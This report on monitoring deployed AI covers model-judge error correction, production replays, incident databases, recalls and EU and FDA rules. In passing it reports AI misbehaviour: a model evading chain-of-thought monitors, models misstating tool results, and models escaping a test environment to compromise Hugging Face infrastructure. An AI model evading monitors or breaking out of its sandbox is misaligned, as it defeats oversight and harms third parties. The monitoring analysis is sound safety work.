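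1. **Sample conversations.** The company draws them at random from a fixed period. Conversations that users complained about would contain more failures, but they would not reveal the overall rate.
2. **Protect privacy.** It leaves out users who have not agreed to this use of their data, and removes names and account details from the rest.
3. **Label the replies.** A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, or a model judge, which is a language model with written grading instructions, marks each conversation as dangerous or not.
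4. **Check a subset by hand.** Doctors label some of the same conversations, including ones that the judge did not flag, to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
5. **Estimate the rate.** The company corrects the flagged share for the judge's errors and calculates a confidence interval.
6. **Compare it with the figure from before release.** The judge and the definition of a failure must be the same in both measurements.

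Williams and colleagues followed a similar procedure on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge to check the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. They reused grading instructions that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards and reported the rates as the judge measured them. The fifth step matters a great deal when failures are this rare.

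### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge flags 0.5% of conversations, and the doctors' checks give it a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.7%. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms:

Flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

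Here, the true rate is (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.997 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.797, or about 0.25%, which is half the flagged share of 0.5%. Among 100,000 conversations, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Dangerous advice | No dangerous advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags the conversation** | 201 | 299 | 500 |
| **Judge does not flag it** | 50 | 99,450 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | 251 | 99,749 | 100,000 |

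Small errors in the judge's estimated specificity have a large effect on the estimated rate of dangerous advice, as with the labels that language models drew from radiology reports. A judge with a specificity of 99.5% would flag 0.5% of conversations even if the chatbot never gave dangerous advice. If doctors had checked 1,000 harmless conversations and found three false alarms, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 99.1% to 99.9%, and the true rate of dangerous advice could be zero. With 30 false alarms among 10,000 harmless conversations, the interval would be narrow enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.1% and 0.4%.

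Doctors can get a more reliable minimum by concentrating on the flagged conversations. If they checked 400 of the 500 and found that 160 were flagged correctly, about 200 of the 500 would be correct, so at least 0.2% of all conversations would contain dangerous advice. The missed cases are much harder to count because there are only 50 among 99,500 unflagged conversations. A doctor who read 2,000 of these at random would expect to find one. A hospital that audits unflagged scans has the same problem, but its missed cases are more than 20 times as common.

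The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in production as in the checked sample. A new model can change those rates by writing in a different style. If the judge began to wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless conversations instead of 0.3%, the flagged share would rise from 0.5% to 0.6% even if the true rate stayed the same. Doctors should therefore check a fresh subset after each release.

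Concealment would instead make the estimate too low. Some judges read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies, to check whether it knowingly deceived a user. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to. If the judge's real sensitivity were 40% instead of 80%, a flagged share of 0.5% would imply a true rate of 0.5%, twice the corrected estimate.

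### Conversations that show a mental-health crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

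The same problem looks smaller when the company counts messages instead of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but that only 0.01% of messages did. The figures can differ this much because a person who mentions a crisis once may send dozens of other messages that week. Figures from different companies or years are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

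At 0.01% of messages, the judge's specificity matters even more than in the medical example. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce that figure even if every message were harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method could change its estimates significantly. Human checks also leave some doubt, because the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies in such conversations were acceptable.

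These estimates describe ChatGPT's users rather than its replies, so monitoring safety also requires measuring how often the chatbot responds badly in those conversations. OpenAI estimated that a change to its model had reduced inadequate replies on mental-health subjects by 65% to 80%. That is encouraging, but the number of people still affected depends on the starting rate. If the model had responded badly to 10% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent, a 65% reduction would still leave 42,000 people a week with a bad reply.

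### Rates predicted before release and seen afterwards

Williams and colleagues used production traffic to predict a new model's failure rates before its release. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge labelled the replies. After release, the team ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compared the two sets of rates.

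Replaying past conversations through a new model avoids some weaknesses of ordinary tests, because the requests come from real users and the model has little reason to suspect a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. In the 13 comparisons where failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, compared with 7 for the hard tests.

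The most demanding trial involved GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The following rates are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
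| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two predictions were very accurate, including the first, which was for a threefold rise. The last was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The prediction for emotional reliance, a harm similar to the one in the GPT-4o episode, was too low by a factor of three.

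Overall, the predictions did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but their average score, which penalised large errors heavily, was slightly worse. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. A company cannot know in advance which rates will change, so the replays are still worth running, but this trial gives little reason to trust any single predicted rate.

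The team registered a first set of predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the release. It then improved its method and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It later corrected errors in the figures used for comparison. Neither set beat the assumption of no change, so the revision does not alter that conclusion.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the software that ran the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main difference they suspected, but they will need a later release to test whether the predictions improve.

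The close agreement between predicted and observed rates in some rows also does not prove that the rates are right, because the same judge produced both. If a judge wrongly flagged 30 of every 100,000 harmless replies both before and after release, the two rates would agree but both would be too high.

Random samples can miss new and rare failures too. With about 700,000 conversations, the team could expect 20 examples of a failure that occurs once in 35,000 replies, and would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least 10. The team assumed that its automated search always finds a new kind of failure that appears at least 10 times. The evidence for this is thin, since the search has had only one new failure to find in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, and found it in a replay that the team ran afterwards. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of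 appearing in a sample of one million.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to replay. An unreleased model that could act on live systems might delete files or leak secrets during the test. For tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated versions side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original task, a copy of the code, records of past tool use and read-only network services, the share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. In OpenAI's later simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

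### Privacy against detail

Each privacy rule removes information that monitoring could use. Williams and colleagues analysed only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. They excluded attachments because of a technical limitation, but this would remove many conversations in which people upload a medical report and ask what it means.

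People may be more likely to choose a temporary chat for a sensitive subject, in which case the remaining conversations would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose a company cannot read 30% of conversations, and dangerous advice is three times as common in them. If the company measured a rate of 0.25% in the other 70%, the overall rate would be 0.40%, but the company could not discover this from the conversations it can read.

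If removing account details prevents the company from linking a person's conversations, it also cannot tell whether 100 bad replies went to 100 people or to one, or whether someone's condition worsened over several weeks. A chatbot company usually doesn't learn what a user did after reading a reply, whereas a hospital can look up what happened to a patient whose scan its tool left unflagged. Most users would object if the chatbot company tried to find out.

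In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a system for studying large numbers of conversations without requiring staff to read them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and gives the rest a title and description. Staff see the groups and their sizes. In a trial on artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, the system reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

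Clio is best suited to finding uses that nobody thought to look for, such as when thousands of people begin to use a chatbot for something new. A model judge, by contrast, searches for failures on a list. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The company could then define the problem and measure it with a judge.

Anthropic acknowledges that the language model Clio uses can misread or misdescribe conversations, and it does not let Clio's results automatically trigger penalties against users. Clio protects privacy through instructions to the model and minimum group sizes, which do not mathematically guarantee that all personal details are removed. The minimum size also hides rare harms. If a group needed 1,000 users to appear, a dangerous pattern affecting 200 people would not appear unless Clio merged it into a larger group, where staff might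 not notice it.

Monitoring every interaction instead of a sample is sometimes worth the loss of privacy. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its users' interests. A sample would be enough to estimate how often this happens, but it would miss most individual cases. Even one case can do serious damage, such as when an agent breaks into another company's system. Merely poor advice rarely justifies the same scrutiny.

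### What model developers disclose

Outsiders see little of this evidence. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score large AI companies on what they make public, gave an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall is not an exact measure of how companies' behaviour changed. Companies were especially secretive about how people use their main models after release and what effects that use has. The index measures disclosure, so a high score would not show that a company's models are safe.

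Companies publish much more about tests before release than about performance after it. Even the test results are difficult to follow over time, because the tests and the judges change. OpenAI warns against directly comparing scores from older system cards with new ones. The comparison by Williams and colleagues is unusual because it gives production rates for named failures, along with predictions that proved inaccurate. But it covers only one company, which chose the categories, ran the judge and holds the conversations.

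Outside researchers can partly check such figures with public data. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations on each of three newer models. The failure rates they measured differed from those in production by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to notice a very large problem, but could hardly use it to verify a company's claim that it had cut a failure rate by a third.

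Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect data on AI systems. This could include monitoring models' reasoning, and it could reveal whether people who received bad advice came to harm, which no company can learn from its own traffic. It would also give more people access to sensitive records. EU law already places some duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

### Models that anyone can download

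Monitoring production traffic requires access to it. The vendor of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The requests and replies then stay on the user's own computers, and the vendor has no conversations to sample.

Vendors of open-weight models also have less control over fixing faults after release. OpenAI was able to change GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night and begin restoring the old version the next day. The vendor of an open-weight model with the same fault could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it. Users can also retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so the versions in use may differ widely from the one the vendor tested.

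Some monitoring of open-weight models is still possible. A company that offers one as an online service can sample its own traffic, and a hospital that runs one can check the replies its staff receive, but neither learns how the model behaves for other users. Researchers can also replay conversations from WildChat or similar datasets on the downloaded model. Unlike outside testers of ChatGPT, they can read the model's full chain of thought. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, withholding it from the judge raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

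Nobody can calculate a failure rate for private use of open-weight models, because nobody knows how many replies the models have given. Evidence of harm comes mainly from cases that someone notices and reports.

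## Incident reports and their limits

An incident report describes a single event in which an AI system caused harm, malfunctioned or nearly did either. For example, a hospital's scan-reading tool might miss a patient's tumour, or an alarm might never reach a nurse. A performance measurement gives a rate, such as misses per 100 diseased patients, so it requires counting the occasions on which the system could have failed. Safety benchmarks are usually rates too, so a collection of incident reports cannot show whether a system meets one.

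The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

Suppose users file 40 reports about tool A over 2 million scans, and 5 reports about tool B over 50,000 scans. Tool A has eight times as many reports, but tool B has five times as many per scan. If tool A's users report one failure in ten and tool B's users report one in two, both tools fail 200 times per million scans.

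A tool can also perform badly without producing any reports. If the sensitivity of the hospital's tool fell to 85%, it would miss 150 diseased patients a month. The radiologist would see their scans without a flag, like those of thousands of healthy patients. If the radiologist also overlooked the disease, the patient might get a diagnosis a year later from a doctor who didn't know that AI had read the earlier scan. Even a doctor who traced the miss to the tool might not report it, because the hospital accepted 100 misses a month at launch. A single case doesn't show whether it is one of those 100 or one of the extra 50.

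If staff reported 1% of misses, the hospital would expect 12 reports a year at 90% sensitivity and 18 at 85%. Even at 90% sensitivity, chance alone would produce 18 or more reports in about one year in sixteen. A training session that persuaded staff to report 2% of misses would double the expected count without any change in the tool.

### The US database of device reports

US law requires vendors, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain events involving medical devices to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules. A vendor must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Poor design, poor labelling and user error can all contribute to a reportable event. Most reports are due within 30 days, but a vendor generally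 has to report within five days when it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

The FDA collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices on the US market to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples accounted for 319 reports, mostly of wrong identifications. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which patients use with a phone app, accounted for another 275, mainly of incorrect readings.

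According to the article, more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its breakdown by product type does not support the 98% figure, because the four types with the most reports account for only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. The reports are still heavily concentrated, but perhaps no more so than for other devices. A product with a large share of the reports is not necessarily dangerous, since it may have more users or a vendor that reports more diligently.

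Vendors and other reporters classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. They classed 84 events as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the DarioHealth monitor, but one report states that the death was unrelated to the device and the other does not indicate that the device was involved. In one of the injury cases, a heart analysis from the company HeartFlow wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. HeartFlow traced the error to a human analyst, not its software. Several of the events reported as glucose monitor malfunctions were user errors, such as testing with expired strips.

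Many reports lacked basic information, and the gaps were larger for AI devices.

| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since the article's counts (610 of 943 reports) give 65%. The missing locations are still a serious problem because an AI system's accuracy can vary between hospitals. Without a location, nobody can check whether ten reports of missed tumours came from ten hospitals or from one with a new scanner. Vendors often cannot fill the gaps later. DarioHealth, for example, recorded that one user refused to help it investigate and another never replied.

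### Why drift and bias do not count as malfunctions

Babic and colleagues argue that filling in the forms better would not solve the main problem. The FDA's category of malfunction covers a device that fails to perform as intended in a way that could cause death or serious injury. If an AI device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may have worked as intended, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, its risk estimates are badly wrong, and no single patient's case would reveal the error.

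The same reasoning applies to drift and diagnostic bias. A hospital must compare groups of patients to discover that a tool has become less sensitive or misses more disease in women than in men. Even unstable results, where two very similar patients receive different diagnoses, take at least two cases to detect. A vendor could arguably report a large fall in sensitivity as a malfunction, but only after someone had measured it.

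Reports also miss tools that are merely useless. If emergency doctors find a tool's advice unhelpful and start to ignore it, they have no malfunction to report, and the vendor and the FDA may never learn of the problem.

The article proposes that vendors send the FDA an update every three months if anything relevant has changed. The update would cover significant changes to the training data and changes in where and on whom hospitals use the device. Vendors would also compare results for similar patients, search for inputs that easily mislead the model, and assess performance across demographic and socioeconomic groups. The FDA would recommend benchmarks and metrics after consulting the industry.

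These updates would bring drift and bias into the reporting system, but only where the vendor knew about them. Babic and colleagues accept that the patients a device is used on can change without the vendor's knowledge. The vendor could also easily miss a scanner upgrade at one hospital. The updates could also include how many times hospitals had used each device, which the FDA needs to know before it can compare products.

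Another proposal is for independent experts to investigate serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would prevent some misclassifications, but it could also delay urgent warnings. It would be safer to file first and correct the report after the investigation.

The article also supports a label, like the nutrition label on food, listing the groups on which the vendor trained and tested the device. A hospital could learn from the label that the vendor tested the device only on, say, middle-aged White men in New York, but not whether the device's performance has changed.

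### Reports, clinical evidence and recalls

A recall is a stronger sign of trouble than a single report, because someone has decided that the product needs action. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. The researchers searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices that vendors issued in 18 European countries. Vendors had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation.

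| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Only 52 of the 903 devices had any report in MAUDE. Recalls were about ten times as common among devices that appeared in at least one of the two sources as among those that appeared in neither, so a report or notice is worth taking seriously. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, and a regulator who relied on these sources would have had no warning of those recalls. Vendors may have found the faults through their own tests or through complaints they did not have to report.

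The table may overstate how often a warning preceded the other recalls. Ren and colleagues recorded whether a report or notice existed by August 2024, not whether it came before the recall. European vendors issue these notices to announce corrective action, so some may describe the recall itself.

The study's main question was whether devices with weaker clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. Vendors had recalled 2.6% of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of the 218 without one, and 7.2% of the 180 for which public documents lacked this information.

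The difference became much less certain once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the devices. Devices with missing information had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall at any given time than devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39). The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under the model's assumptions, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues treated the result as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

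Software combined with a physical device had 4.45 times the recall risk of standalone software (interval 1.92 to 10.66), which was the clearest result. Hardware faults could explain some of this difference. Devices with reported usage problems also had a higher recall risk, with a ratio of 3.33, but the interval is very wide (0.97 to 10.71). Ren and colleagues write that such problems "most often triggered recalls", but their evidence shows only that recalled devices often had reports of usage problems, not that those problems caused the recalls.

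### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires vendors, which the Act calls providers, to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary of draft EU guidance, lists the harms that count: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

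A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |

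The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

The rule is much narrower for medical devices. Under Article 73, their providers have to report only violations of fundamental rights, because separate EU laws on medical devices already cover injuries and deaths. If the hospital's tool missed a tumour and the patient died, those laws would determine whether the vendor had to report it. Article 73 might apply if the tool's errors amounted to unlawful discrimination against an ethnic group, but the vendor would probably need performance figures for each group to recognise this.

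Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. In the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

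Providers also lack final guidance. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. The final version was still missing after the amendment, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

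### Voluntary reports and public databases

Voluntary schemes can cover events that the law does not require anyone to report. ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, has run a free and confidential problem-reporting network since 1972. In August 2026 it extended the network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. A radiologist can report a wrong AI result even if someone caught it before it affected the patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI warns vendors, hospitals and regulators.

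Staff can report only the errors they recognise. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the year before the survey, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they do not give an error rate. ECRI acknowledges that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools are wrong.

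The FDA has hired ECRI to help fill that gap by developing a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in real use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the organisation was looking for hospitals to take part and had begun to receive AI reports through its network. He did not give a timetable or the value of the contract.

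Public databases also cover AI outside medicine. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news articles as evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which searches the news automatically. The European Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to be consistent with the OECD's work.

Because these databases depend on the news, they are a poor guide to how common different harms are. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance on a city street attracts witnesses and reporters, but a tumour that software misses on a scan usually doesn't. Languages and countries with less press coverage will also have fewer entries. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, AI may have caused more harm, more people may have used it, or journalists may have become more interested in it.

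### Finding harms that nobody chose to measure

Reports are better than metrics at revealing unexpected kinds of harm, because a metric counts only the failures that someone defined in advance. MAUDE contains just two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. In both, the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Neither patient suffered severe harm, but another such failure could be fatal. A hospital that tracked only the accuracy of the heart-rate readings would have missed the problem. Similarly, measuring the rate of unsafe chatbot replies could not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face.

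A report can also lead to a new measurement. Suppose three radiologists report that the hospital's tool has missed disease in patients with metal implants. The hospital cannot tell from three cases how often this happens, but it now knows which patients to check. It could search its records for 60 patients with implants and a confirmed diagnosis, then check the tool's original results. If the tool had missed 21 of them, its miss rate in this group would be 35%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 48%, compared with 10% for patients overall. The hospital could then have radiologists read these patients' scans without the tool, warn the vendor, and add the group to its regular monitoring.

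## What laws and regulators expect

The hospital discovered its tool's weakness with metal implants only because three radiologists happened to report missed cases. Laws on monitoring determine whether vendors and hospitals must look for such weaknesses. Most require a written plan for collecting data, but very few state how well a system must perform once it is in use.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

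The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the text of the EU's main rule on post-deployment monitoring, as amended in July 2026. Vendors of high-risk AI systems must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, it must cover interactions with other AI systems, such as when one tool decides which scans another will read first.

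Those requirements include accuracy. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life, and the vendor must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The vendor of the scan-reading tool might declare a sensitivity of 90%. It can compare later results with that figure, but it chose the figure itself, and the Act does not specify whether a drop to 86% would still be appropriate.

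Vendors also depend on hospitals for much of the data, and Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide it. Suppose 40 hospitals of equal size use the tool and 10 share their biopsy results. If the tool finds 90% of diseased patients at those 10 and 80% at the other 30, the vendor will report 90%, although the true figure across all 40 is 82.5%. Hospitals that share data may well have newer scanners and more staff.

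Article 26 places a lighter duty on deployers. A hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, use them to monitor the system, and assign competent people to oversee it. If it has reason to think the tool endangers patients, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. Article 26 does not require the hospital to check unflagged patients for disease, so it could comply without ever calculating the tool's sensitivity. A vendor could require a monthly audit in its instructions, but a demanding audit would make the product harder to sell.

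Solaiman argues in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) that hospitals around the world deploy AI without a coherent framework and that the Act's protections have little relevance to health care. The second claim seems too strong, because a duty to track accuracy over a product's lifetime matters to patients. But he is right that the law focuses much more on the people who make AI than on those who use it on patients.

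None of these duties has much practical effect yet, because they start with the other postponed high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The original Article 72 required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The July amendment weakened this to guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission meets that deadline, vendors of recruitment tools will have three months to adapt their plans, and vendors of medical AI will have eleven.

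### The EU's medical device rules

Until August 2028, the EU's Medical Device Regulation will matter more to the vendor of a scan-reading tool. It has applied since May 2021 and covers devices with or without AI. Every manufacturer must have a post-market surveillance system and a plan for it. The plan must include suitable indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. Manufacturers must also watch for statistically significant increases in less serious incidents. Makers of devices in the higher risk classes must regularly write a safety report, at least once a year for the riskiest devices.

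The Regulation therefore requires a threshold but does not specify its value. One vendor could promise to investigate if sensitivity fell below 85%, and another could choose 75% for a tool with the same purpose. The main outside check on the threshold is a notified body, an organisation that certifies devices for the EU market, which reviews the vendor's documents and may object if the threshold is weak.

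Once the high-risk rules start, Article 72 will let medical device vendors add the AI Act's requirements to their existing monitoring plans instead of writing separate ones, provided the level of protection is equivalent. The quality of monitoring under the AI Act will therefore depend partly on how well vendors already monitor their devices.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet these duties, which the Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026.

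Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to monitor their models after release. The code suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. It also suggests watching public forums and software repositories, one of the few methods that work for open-weight models. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models.

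The code concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that began to give worse medical advice would usually fall outside them. Each company defines its own risk levels for the four dangers and explains which levels it considers acceptable, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

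### The FDA's unfinished guidance

In the US, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their lives, and it was still a draft in December 2026. The draft recommends that vendors monitor devices for drift and explain in their applications how they will monitor them. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the agency was reviewing comments and planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

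FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the guidance on the B-list, which covers documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Even when finished, it will not bind vendors, because FDA guidance describes one acceptable way to meet the law and leaves others open. Vendors already have binding duties to handle complaints and report certain incidents, but neither duty requires them to calculate sensitivity.

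The FDA finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans and reissued it in August 2025. In such a plan, a vendor describes future changes to an AI device, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the vendor can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed tests.

These plans come closer to an official benchmark than anything else in the FDA's approach, because the agency reviews the pass mark. Suppose the vendor of the scan-reading tool wants to retrain it for new scanners, and the plan requires the new version to flag at least 88% of a set of diseased scans. The size of that set matters as much as the pass mark, because a version with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about 25% of the time on 100 scans but only about 3% of the time on 500.

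However, a change control plan covers only changes the vendor makes to the device. If a hospital upgraded its scanners and the tool's sensitivity fell, the plan's tests would not apply because the vendor would have changed nothing.

### Questions about real-world performance

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which metrics people used and over what period, what prompted them to investigate, and how they defined a decline in performance. It was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already used at scale. The agency said the request did not propose any policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

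24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* summarises the reply from the American Hospital Association, which wanted the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and fit any new requirements into existing rules. The association also warned that some hospitals might lack the money and equipment for monitoring, especially rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A rule that ignored this could lead such hospitals to give up useful tools, but without monitoring, their patients would be the last to benefit from warnings about unsafe tools.

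In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA said it is considering tests loosely inspired by how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. It proposes evaluating "the final user-facing device" rather than the underlying model alone (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes monitoring that might follow authorisation, in which vendors could periodically repeat the benchmark tests, ask clinicians to review samples of the device's outputs, and watch for drift. Repeating a fixed test would show whether the device had changed, but not whether the mix of patients had. Reviewing samples could show both if the clinicians saw recent cases and knew what later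 happened to the patients.

The paper also discusses devices built on another company's model. If that company updates the model, the device may behave differently even though its vendor has changed nothing. The FDA asked how vendors should detect such changes. A vendor could run the same set of cases every day and compare the answers, if its contract gave it enough access to the model.

The most important question the FDA asked is whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and some rare failures will appear only in wide use anyway. But it would mean partly testing devices on patients, so it makes sense only if monitoring would find serious faults quickly and someone had the power to withdraw the device. The FDA also asked how to divide the monitoring work between vendors, clinicians,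 hospitals and professional bodies.

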